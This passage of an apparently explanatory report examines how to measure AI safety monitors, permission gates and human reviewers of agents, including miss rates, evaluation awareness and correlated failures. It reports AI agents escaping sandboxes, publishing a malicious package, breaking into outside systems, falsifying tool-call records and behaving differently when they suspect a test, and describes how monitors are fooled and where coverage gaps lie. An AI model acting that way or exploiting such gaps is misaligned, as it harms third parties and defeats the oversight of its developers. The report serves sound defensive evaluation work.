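The 45% covers only the runs in which the model tried to escape. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The model was also a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

Monitors that read the agent's reasoning have a related problem. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports on OpenAI's study of whether models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning and whether they can control what the written reasoning contains. Either ability could help a model avoid these monitors. According to the study, models will probably become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems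 that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The previous best was problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's findings, say that some of the properties that this monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

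A better-behaved agent can therefore do as much harm as the one it replaces. If it makes a quarter as many dangerous attempts but the monitor misses four times the share, the same number go unnoticed.

### The same monitor with a different mix

Dangerous actions vary in how hard they are to recognise, so the overall miss rate depends on how many there are of each type:

overall miss rate = sum over types of (share of dangerous actions × miss rate for that type)

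Suppose a monitor misses 5% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones.

| Easy : hard | From easy cases | From hard cases | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 : 10 | 0.9 × 5% = 4.5% | 0.1 × 60% = 6% | 10.5% |
| 50 : 50 | 0.5 × 5% = 2.5% | 0.5 × 60% = 30% | 32.5% |

The overall rate triples even though the monitor treats every case as it did before. The same formula works for false denials if types of harmless task replace types of danger. For instance, a gate that often blocks legitimate deletions will have a higher false-deny rate in a team that deletes a lot of files.

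Real differences between types can be just as large. In one of the tests that Griffin and colleagues ran, the monitor missed 22.7% of harmful records. It missed 74% of those in which the agent removed a rule requiring hardware keys for logins, and 45% of those in which it exempted servers from a check on public internet addresses. It missed almost none of the other three types. Without the login-rule records, the overall miss rate would have been about 11%. (Each type had only about 20 records, so the individual rates are rough.)

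If a team knows the new mix of cases, it can reweight its old results instead of running a new test. Each test case gets a weight equal to its type's share of live cases divided by that type's share of test cases. Suppose the test had 900 easy cases with 45 misses and 100 hard cases with 60 misses, and live cases are now half easy and half hard. Each easy case gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, and each hard case gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The weighted total is 45 × 0.56 + 60 × 5 = 325 misses in 1,000 cases, a miss rate of 32.5%.

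The reweighted estimate is less precise because half of it now depends on only 100 cases. Its standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, three times what it was for the original mix. The team also needs an audit to learn the live mix of dangerous actions, including those nobody caught. If it knows only that hard cases make up between 10% and 50% of them, it should report a miss rate of 10.5% to 32.5%.

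Reweighting can't account for a type of dangerous action that the test left out, because there are no results to reweight. The team can only set limits on the overall miss rate. If 10% of dangerous actions are of an untested type and the other 90% have a miss rate of 10.5%, the overall miss rate is between 9.5% (if the monitor catches all actions of the untested type) and 19.5% (if it misses them all).

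It also fails if the miss rate within a type has changed. A new agent may take the same dangerous action but explain it differently, and the explanation can determine whether the monitor flags the action.

### Replaying real incidents

That happened in one of four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during a cybersecurity exercise. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from, and 15 systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real.

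Anthropic then ran its monitors and Claude Code's auto mode on the records of three of the incidents, a method called back-testing. The offline monitor, which reads records after the event, was a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a second filter.

| Model in the incident | Offline monitor | Actions auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% with the reasoning removed | 66% |
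| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | 55% |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident, but only because the model mentioned the harm | 7% |

Anthropic concludes that the offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning "convinces the monitor the activity is permitted". Removing the reasoning from every record would have fixed this, but it would probably have made the monitor miss the internal model's incident. In that incident, the monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results, and Anthropic thinks it would probably have caught nothing if the model hadn't noticed the harm and written about it.

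Auto mode does not read a model's reasoning, yet it did worst on the internal model's record. Anthropic suggests that this record looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode was instructed not to block.

Back-testing has a big advantage over staged attacks because it uses misconduct that really happened. Nobody has to argue that the cases are realistic, and they can contain oddities that no tester would have thought of. For example, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A team can also use the records for controlled experiments, such as removing the reasoning and changing nothing else, and rerun them whenever it changes the monitor.

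Three incidents are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. Anthropic judges that auto mode would have stopped two of them, and one miss in three gives a 95% interval of 6% to 79%. That interval also assumes the cases are independent, but the same partner built all the exercises. The percentages in the table don't make the estimate more precise, because they are shares of the actions in a record, and many of those actions may have been harmless.

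Incidents also contain only dangerous sessions, so they can't be used to measure false denials. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which stop users from getting help with hacking, would have blocked all three sessions within the first 7,000 tokens. But the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise, so the classifiers would probably have blocked a safe exercise too. Anthropic doesn't use them in its cybersecurity tests because they flag too much.

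An incident is also no longer a held-out case once the developers have studied it. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour, but it built them to detect this kind of sandbox escape. Success on these records shows that the monitors work on a known problem, and they may do less well on a new one.

A team can replay only the incidents it has found. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records but missed a group that contained one of the four incidents. A later scan of 481 million records found no others of similar severity. Claude did the final review in that scan, so both the scan and a monitor built on Claude could miss an incident that Claude classifies as harmless.

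Finally, a recording can't show how the agent would have reacted to a block. Anthropic partly dealt with this by restarting the agents from the point of a block. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and hit another block, while Opus 4.7 generally dropped its attack on the real target. These trials were too few to show how often an agent would eventually get through.

Replacing the agent makes the records even less relevant. Griffin and colleagues point out that real misconduct by an old model is not a sample of a new model's behaviour. Anthropic started newer models from points in the old records just before the harmful steps and let each take one turn. In the internal model's record, Mythos 5.1 refrained about 75% of the time and Opus 5 almost never did. Anthropic cautions that these results are not a reliable guide to the newer models' behaviour, because each was continuing a session that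 another model had begun.

### Agents that suspect a test

To estimate how often a new agent will attempt something dangerous, a developer usually has to put it in a simulated situation and watch. The agent may notice. If it behaves differently when it suspects a test, then the measured rate of attempts is biased:

measured rate = real rate × (1 − s + s × k)

Here s is the share of test runs in which the agent suspects a test, and k is the rate of dangerous attempts in those runs divided by the rate in the other runs. We assume that the agent never suspects a test in real use. If s is 90% and the agent never misbehaves when it suspects a test, k is 0 and the measured rate is a tenth of the real one. If s is still 90% but suspicion makes the agent three times as likely to misbehave, perhaps because it thinks nothing is at stake, the measured rate is 2.8 times the real one.

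In UK AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, though it did not necessarily believe it was or act on the possibility. In 43% of records for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's own audits found that awareness of a test shaped something the model did, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. It therefore reports something close to the formula's s, but not k.

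The evidence on k is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempted models to cheat, run with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced cheating from 57% to 53% of runs for Claude Fable 5.1, and from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, k fell from about 0.9 to 0.2 between two versions of one model, and a correction worked out for the old version would be useless for the new one.

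OpenAI found a bias in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions, such as how to respond to a warning or restriction, in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. This effect could also explain the change in Fable 5.2, since the added line disclosed that the benchmark measured behaviour.

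Anthropic's simulated versions of its incidents also suggest that suspicion can make behaviour worse. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had expressed a correct belief that the situation was in some way fake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which studied a separate incident during UK AISI's own testing, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise against discounting such results. In their simulations, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and it often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

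A test result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the real rate of attempts. Throwing out the runs in which the agent mentions a test doesn't solve the problem. If the agent mentions one in 96% of runs, only 40 of 1,000 would remain. Those runs would not be typical, and the agent might still have suspected a test without writing it down. A developer can learn more by running the same test with and without a hint about its purpose, to estimate how much the hint changes the agent's behaviour, and by comparing behaviour in tests with similar decisions in real use. OpenAI has begun to track the difference between tests and real use directly.

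An agent's suspicion that it is being watched can also bias the monitor's miss rate. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. A monitor tested on the fuller reasoning of unsuspecting agents may have less reasoning to check once it is deployed.

### Keeping the figures current

The easiest precaution is to report results by category, with the number of cases and misses in each. Anyone with a different mix of cases from the tester's can then apply the mixture formula. Known dangers with no test cases should have their own row, marked "not tested", so that readers don't assume the overall rate covers them.

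A team can also plant test cases in live use. It mixes records of known dangerous actions into the stream the monitor reads, or submits such actions to the gate with execution switched off, and counts how many get through. The agent never sees the planted cases, so they can't make it suspicious. Suppose the monitor normally misses 10% of planted cases and the team plants ten a week. If the team sets an alarm to go off when the monitor misses nine or more of the 40 cases in four weeks, the alarm has a 1.5% chance of going off if the miss rate is still 10% and an 89% chance if it has risen to 30%. The people who respond to flags need a quick way to find out whether a case was planted, and the team must leave planted cases out of its statistics on real danger.

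Planted cases can show that the monitor has become worse at catching known dangers, but not that the real dangers have changed. Drift alarms compare recent traffic with the test set, using measures that need no labels, such as which tools the agent uses, how much reasoning it writes and what share of its actions reach the gate.

A team can learn almost nothing about misses from the number of flags, though that number is the easiest thing to watch. The gate with 100 dangerous actions in a million, a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-deny rate blocks 10,089 actions. If its miss rate jumped to 60%, it would block 10,039, a drop of 50 in a count that varies by about 100 from chance alone. A drift alarm can help a team decide where to look, but somebody still has to audit the traffic to find out whether the error rates have changed.

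*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming among the ways OpenAI evaluates its internal monitors. Combining these methods makes sense because recorded cases stay the same between tests, so different results reveal changes in the monitor, while audits pick up changes in the traffic.

Because alarms can miss gradual or hidden changes, a team should also write down in advance which events make it measure again.

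| Event | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| New agent model | Attempts, coverage and both error rates, on new records from that agent |
| New monitor model, instructions or threshold | Both error rates, on held-out and planted cases |
| New tool, permission or group of users | Coverage, false denials on the new tasks, misses on the new dangers |
| Incident or near miss | The monitor's result on the record, and on variants of it |
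| Drift alarm | Error rates in the traffic that changed |
| A fixed period with none of these | Everything, on new cases |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes continuous assessment by outside evaluators working inside AI companies, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes, and detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also lists unannounced assessments as an option, which would make it harder for a company to prepare its systems for the day of the test. In an early trial, one evaluator from the research organisation METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

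The list should also include what stops until the new results are in. Otherwise people will keep using the old error rate simply because they have no other. UK AISI paused its riskiest tests after agents in its cybersecurity tests acted against real people. It resumed most of its testing about two months after reporting the incident, once it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

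## Human reviewers and several layers together

A monitor that reads finished sessions prevents nothing unless its flag reaches someone who recognises the danger and acts in time. Dangerous actions can drop out at every step on the way, so the monitor's own miss rate covers only part of the problem. For a monitored system:

caught in time = coverage × flagged × kept by later filters × escalated by a reviewer × soon enough

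Each factor is a share of the dangerous actions left after the previous step. The filters are needed because monitors usually raise far more flags than people can read. The last factor is the share of escalated cases in which someone acts before the harm occurs.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 dangerous actions:

| Step | Share surviving the step | Actions left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the action | 95% | 950 |
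| The monitor flags it | 90% | 855 |
| The filters keep the flag | 80% | 684 |
| A reviewer escalates it | 90% | 616 |
| Someone acts in time | 90% | 554 |

The system catches 55% of dangerous actions, although no single step loses more than a fifth of them. A monitor that flagged every dangerous action would raise the total to only 62%, while filters that lost none would raise it to 69%.

Multiplying the shares is correct only if the tester measures each one on cases that reached that step. A reviewer who escalates 90% of blatant cases may escalate far fewer of the subtle ones. The safest method is to plant dangerous cases at the start and follow them through every step.

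### Actions that no monitor reads

In a March 2026 test of Anthropic's internal monitoring, METR found large gaps in coverage. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitoring did not cover agent traffic from outside Claude Code and missed all calls to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. METR also found a flaw in how the system identified agent traffic, which could leave some of it mostly unmonitored. Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

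In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that such gaps probably act like a fixed reduction in the catch rate, because the model did not seem to know about them. That assumption is fair for accidents but fails for an agent that learns which traffic goes unread, since the agent could do all its damage in that traffic.

OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored. But coverage in the formula is the share of dangerous actions that are monitored, which can be very different from the share of traffic. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' reasoning on the cybersecurity tests involved, so their coverage for that incident was zero. OpenAI later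 extended its monitoring requirements to such tests.

The record a monitor reads can also be incomplete or false. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the incident and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Charnock and colleagues add that agents had falsified the record of their own tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

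### Flags that no person sees

Anthropic's April report gives unusually detailed figures for the steps between a monitor and the human reviewers. One monitor flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it read. Automatic filters then discarded 95% of those flags, and a summarising tool sent a researcher about 30 summaries a week. Researchers read about 50 sessions a week in total, including those flagged by a second monitor.

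To test the filters, Anthropic planted five transcripts from a red-team exercise in a day's traffic, and the filters forwarded four. That is the 80% in the example above, but with only five cases the 95% interval runs from 38% to 96%. Anthropic did not test the filters behind the second monitor, and it regularly changed its filters without measuring how many dangerous cases the changes caused them to miss.

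In two real incidents, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, so a test of the monitor alone would have counted them as catches, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline. Anthropic thinks the filters focused on the most serious kinds of risk and so dropped both incidents.

The monitor's own catch rate also depended heavily on the test, so no single number can stand for "flagged" in the formula. The monitor flagged every transcript in one set of synthetic misconduct and 87% of the attacks in a harder benchmark, but only 63% of those attacks when they followed a very long stretch of harmless work. It caught almost none of the attacks that used the METR tester's best strategy.

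By August, Anthropic's monitors were flagging about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people still read about 50 of them. If the filters chose those 50 at random, a dangerous flagged transcript would have about a one in 2,000 chance of reaching a reviewer, so whether reviewers see dangerous transcripts depends almost entirely on how well the filters choose.

### Reviewers who are slow or wrong

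Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that nobody appears to have published a test of the people who review these flags. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. The 90% figure for reviewers in the example is therefore a guess.

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research propose planting flaws throughout the agents' activity and measuring the share that neither monitors nor people catch. Other industries already do this. The US Transportation Security Administration inserts fake images of weapons into airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but they don't. Planted cases probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people behave differently when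 they suspect a test.

Such a test takes a long time when people review so little. Measuring a 10% miss rate to within 5 percentage points requires about 145 dangerous cases. If 5 of the 50 sessions that researchers read each week were planted, reviewing that many cases would take 29 weeks.

Delay is easier to measure, because the logs already contain the times. Pistillo and colleagues add up the time from the action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A faster monitor could have shortened the run by at most 15 minutes. At Anthropic, people almost always review a flagged transcript within a week of its creation, and within a few days when a model is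 newly deployed.

Whether a week is soon enough depends on the harm. If an agent deletes a database that has no backup, the damage is complete within seconds. A monitor that reads only finished sessions, however accurate, then scores zero on the last factor. If the agent hides a flaw in code that won't be released for a month, a week's delay may do no harm. A team should therefore calculate the chain separately for each kind of harm.

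Delay also grows when many flags arrive at once. If an incident raised 5,000 flags, reviewers who clear 50 a week would need 100 weeks to get through them. A company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency, but review times from an ordinary week don't show how quickly it could find them.

### What companies report

Outsiders can't fill in the chain from what companies publish. That is the main complaint of GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the filters to a person. (The five planted transcripts are a small exception.)

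OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Estimates from two lists have the same weakness. According to IT Brief UK, about 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts in five months, out of tens of millions of agent records, and many of those conversations came from OpenAI's own red-teaming. This count, like any count of flags, reveals little about how many cases the monitor missed.

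GovAI makes five recommendations, which correspond closely to the factors in the formula.

| GovAI's recommendation | Factor |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs that monitors read, for each type of deployment | Coverage |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review | Flagged × kept by filters |
| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | Escalated |
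| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Soon enough |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks a model might attempt | Whether the test results apply to real use |

An outsider could use the second and third figures to calculate how many test attacks end in an escalation, a number no company has published. The first figure, the share of outputs that monitors read, can be high even if the dangerous outputs are among those they don't read, though a breakdown by type of deployment makes such gaps easier to spot. The fourth, the time to detection, leaves out the time between detection and response, which was most of the delay in OpenAI's incident.

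### How often people stop a dangerous command

The evidence on human approvers is better. Anthropic compared them with auto mode in a study of 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands.

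The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands at the same rate, by late in a session they were barely more likely to stop a dangerous command than a harmless one. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve. Many of those rejections are probably about preferences rather than danger, but the higher rate suggests that people read less routine requests more carefully.

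The study's hired testers had no code or data of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a live system. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Each tester saw one planted command, so the results don't show whether people become more alert after catching one. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the commands at random points. If it didn't, part of the fall from 17% to 5% could be because the people or sessions that reached 50 prompts differed from the rest.

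The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which probably helped the classifier. Ji and colleagues found that an earlier version caught only 30% of the dangerous actions it examined when the user's limits were unclear. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands each side stopped, or how many different commands it used. If there were only a few dozen, the 89% comes from far fewer independent cases than 1,053. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it reported the results in an article announcing that the product would become the default.

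None of these limits seems large enough to reverse a 75-percentage-point gap on obvious dangers. But 13.6% is a poor estimate of what an attentive engineer would catch, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing.

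### When two layers miss the same things

Multiplying the miss rates of two layers gives their combined miss rate only if their errors are independent. In that case, a gate that misses 10% of dangerous actions and a reviewer who misses 20% would together miss 2%. The tester study makes it possible to check whether the errors are independent. Anthropic reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 commands and the human alone stopped 6. The other counts follow by subtraction.

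| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People missed 86.4% of the 1,053 commands and the classifier missed 11.0%. If their errors had been independent, the two would have missed about 100 of the same commands (9.5%), but they missed 110 (10.4%). The difference looks small only because people caught so few commands. They caught 6 of the classifier's 116 misses, compared with about 16 expected if the errors were independent. People stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, assuming the cases were independent.

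In general:

share missed by both = (miss rate of A × miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the layers tend to miss the same cases, and here it is about 0.9 percentage points. It can be positive even if the layers don't influence each other, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of all dangerous actions are easy and half are hard, and each layer misses 5% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Each layer then misses 25% overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives 6.3%, but both layers actually miss 10.3% of dangerous actions, nearly all of them hard cases.

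Without paired results, a team can set only wide limits on the combined miss rate of two layers. If each layer misses 10%, the combined rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%. The team can narrow this range by running the second layer on the cases that the first one missed. Even this large study had only 116 such cases, and the 95% interval for the share that people caught is 2% to 11%.

The study also tested people and the classifier separately. In a working system, people might see only the few commands the classifier couldn't settle. They might then pay more attention, or assume the classifier had already checked the commands. The only way to find out is to test people and the classifier together.

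The same mistake can affect estimates for repeated attempts. Part of Anthropic's case for offline monitoring is that a misaligned model would probably attack more than once, giving the monitor several chances to catch it. But if the monitor missed the first attempt because of a gap in coverage, it would probably miss the second for the same reason.

A second attempt is also not certain. Anthropic calculates that a model attacking at random over many opportunities is more likely than not to attack either never or at least twice. But a model that averages one attack has a 63% chance of attacking at all, and in 58% of those cases it attacks exactly once. Once a model has attacked, a second attack is more likely than not only if the average is above about 1.3.

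### Monitors that read the same evidence

One lesson in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident is that security controls must be independent of one another. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that whether monitors read different evidence mattered much more than whether they were built on models from different companies.

In the experiment, an agent proposes to pay a supplier, and monitors check the payment before it goes through. The evidence comes from three independent sources: the invoice email, the company's own record of the supplier and the supplier's web portal. Zanolini ran four small open models on each source, making twelve monitors. Some attacks tried to get a fraudulent payment approved, and others tried to get a correct one blocked. In the main study, Zanolini fixed the predictions and success criteria before collecting any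 data.

The attacks that reliably got frauds approved corrupted a source and fooled only the monitors that read it. Across pairs of monitors, the rank correlation with failing together was 0.70 for sharing a source and 0.01 for sharing a model family. Three monitors that read the same forged invoice therefore offer little more protection than one, even if different companies built them.

Attacks that blocked correct payments affected many more monitors. All twelve monitors read the written justification that the agent attaches to each payment, and misleading text in it could make eight to ten of them refuse a correct payment.

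This makes counting votes a poor rule. A forged invoice can fool all four monitors that read it, so a simple count is safe only if it requires at least five approvals. But if misleading text makes eight monitors reject a correct payment, only four are left to approve it, and the rule blocks it. Zanolini proposes approving a payment when the monitors that approve it have, between them, read at least two different sources. A forged invoice alone then can't get a fraudulent payment approved, and two approvals can be enough for a correct one.

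On attacks not used to tune the rules, the two-source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best vote-counting rule, which gave more weight to more accurate monitors, blocked 7.4%. Both approved 0.1% of frauds. A simple majority vote blocked 57% of correct payments. Most of the correct payments in the test were under attack, so these are not the false-deny rates a company would see on an ordinary day.

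Zanolini also predicted that some rule for combining the twelve monitors' verdicts could withstand every measured attack without paying a fraud or blocking a correct payment. This worst-case prediction failed. Under one attack, only two monitors still reliably approved correct payments, and both had read the invoice. The two-source rule blocks a payment that has only those approvals. A looser rule would allow it, but would also pay a fraud whenever a forged invoice fooled the same two monitors, so no rule could get both cases right. Zanolini reports this as a negative result, as the plan required.

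Adding a thirteenth monitor solved the problem for the attacks in the study. This monitor was an ordinary program that compared the payment's details with the company's supplier record, so persuasive text could not change its result, though a forged record still could. With this program included, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, and the best vote-counting rule blocked 5.8%.

The two-source rule's advantage also depends on misleading text being able to sway some of the monitors. In a later test, for which no predictions were fixed in advance, monitors built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ignored such text. The two-source rule and a plain two-out-of-three vote did equally well in that test, with no errors on the held-out cases.

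All of this comes from one synthetic payment task, in which three independent records could each confirm the details. A shell command rarely has three such records, but shared evidence can limit coding monitors too. A second classifier that read the same stripped transcript as auto mode's classifier also couldn't determine who owned a job. A monitor that read the tool results, or the effects of a trial run as CAPER does, might catch what the first one missed. Zanolini suggests code changes, checked against tests and a specification, as one of the next tasks to try.

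## From error rates to a deployment decision

A company deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised needs to know how much harm will get past its safety layer. The miss rate is only one part of that calculation:

expected uncaught harm = number of actions × base rate × end-to-end false-allow rate × severity

Severity is the average cost of each dangerous action that gets through.

Suppose a company makes these estimates for one month:

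| Factor | Middle estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000,000 | exact, from the logs |
| Base rate | 100 per million | 33 to 300 per million |
| End-to-end false-allow rate | 30% | 15% to 60% |
| Severity | $2,000 | $200 to $20,000 |

The middle estimates give 30 misses and $60,000 of harm. Multiplying all the low values gives $1,000, and multiplying all the high ones gives $3.6 million, but the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The ranges run from the middle estimate divided by about 3, 2 and 10 to the middle estimate multiplied by the same numbers. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal (as likely to be too high by a given multiple as too low), the ranges combine like this:

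combined multiple = exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 10)²)) ≈ 14

The 95% range for the harm is therefore about $4,000 to $840,000. The expected harm, the average over the whole distribution, is about $150,000. This is well above the middle estimate because the high values are so far above that estimate.

Measuring the false-allow rate perfectly would only reduce the multiple from 14 to 13, while knowing the severity exactly would reduce it to less than 4. A team in this position would learn more from working out what its agents could destroy than from running another thousand test cases.

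Severity also has to be the average for the dangerous actions that get through, which may differ from the average for all dangerous actions. Suppose nine in ten dangerous actions cost $100 each and the tenth costs $20,000. If the gate misses 30% of both kinds, the expected harm is $627 per dangerous action. If it misses 33% of the $100 actions and 3% of the $20,000 actions, its overall miss rate is still 30%, but the expected harm is only about $90. It is safer to calculate expected harm separately for each kind and add up the results.

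There is little published evidence on base rates. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5 caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). This rate, under 100 per million, excludes attempts the monitor missed and other dangers, such as accidental deletions. A base rate of 100 per million is therefore a reasonable example, but it has not been measured.

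### How strict the gate should be

Let M be the cost of a miss, D the cost of a false denial and p the chance that a particular action is dangerous. Allowing the action has an expected cost of p × M, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. Blocking is cheaper if

p > D / (D + M)

If a miss costs 999 times as much as a false denial, the gate should block anything with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. Few gates produce reliable probabilities, though, so in practice a team compares the settings it has. A stricter setting is worth using if

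M / D > extra false denials / extra dangerous actions stopped

Auto mode provides a real example, because its strict first stage could run alone or with the second. With the error rates that Anthropic published in March 2026 and an assumed 100 dangerous actions in a million, the two settings compare like this:

| | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 93.4 | 84,992 |
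| Both stages | 83.0 | 4,000 |
| Difference | 10.4 | 80,992 |

Using both stages is better than having no gate if a miss is more than 48 times as bad as a false denial (4,000 / 83). Stage 1 alone is better than both stages only if a miss is more than about 7,800 times as bad (80,992 / 10.4). The two-stage design is therefore the best of the three options over the wide range between these ratios. If dangerous actions are ten times as common, the upper ratio falls to about 780.

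If a false denial wastes one minute, 7,800 of them waste 130 hours. The rule then depends on whether the average miss is worse than losing 130 hours of work. Some misses certainly would be. Anthropic reports that in one internal session, auto mode stopped Claude from killing processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and deleting training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. But the average also includes minor misses.

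The break-even ratio of 7,800 is very uncertain. The figure of 10.4 extra catches is based on about five of the 52 real dangerous actions in Anthropic's test, and with so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 22. The break-even ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 3,800 to 17,000, even if the base rate is exactly right.

The rule also gives every false denial the same weight, but the twentieth in a session interrupts the user. At stage 1's false-deny rate, a session would reach that point after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. Users might also switch the gate off. If using stage 1 alone led users to move more than 11% of their work to a mode with no gate, it would stop fewer dangerous actions in total than the two stages do.

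A single ratio can't suit every kind of harm either, because a developer can restore a deleted branch from a copy but can't recall a leaked password. Anthropic has since put data theft in a category that the classifier is designed never to approve, so users who want to send the data have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### Choosing what to compare it with

Anthropic wrote in March that whether auto mode's 17% miss rate is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". Auto mode was a big improvement for someone who had switched off all permission checks, but Anthropic conceded that it was arguably a step back for someone who carefully read every request.

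With no gate, all 100 dangerous actions in the example go ahead. A person who approves requests out of habit might stop about 14 of them, judging by Anthropic's study of paid testers, though the dangers in that study were more obvious. The study gives no figure for a careful reviewer. A sandbox can stop every action that would reach outside it, but someone has to configure it for each new capability, and work that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A sandbox may therefore suit an agent that only edits and tests code, but not one that deploys software, which has to reach outside it.

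The right comparison for auto mode is what people would do without it. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had either bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. For many users, a person who reads every request is therefore an unrealistic baseline.

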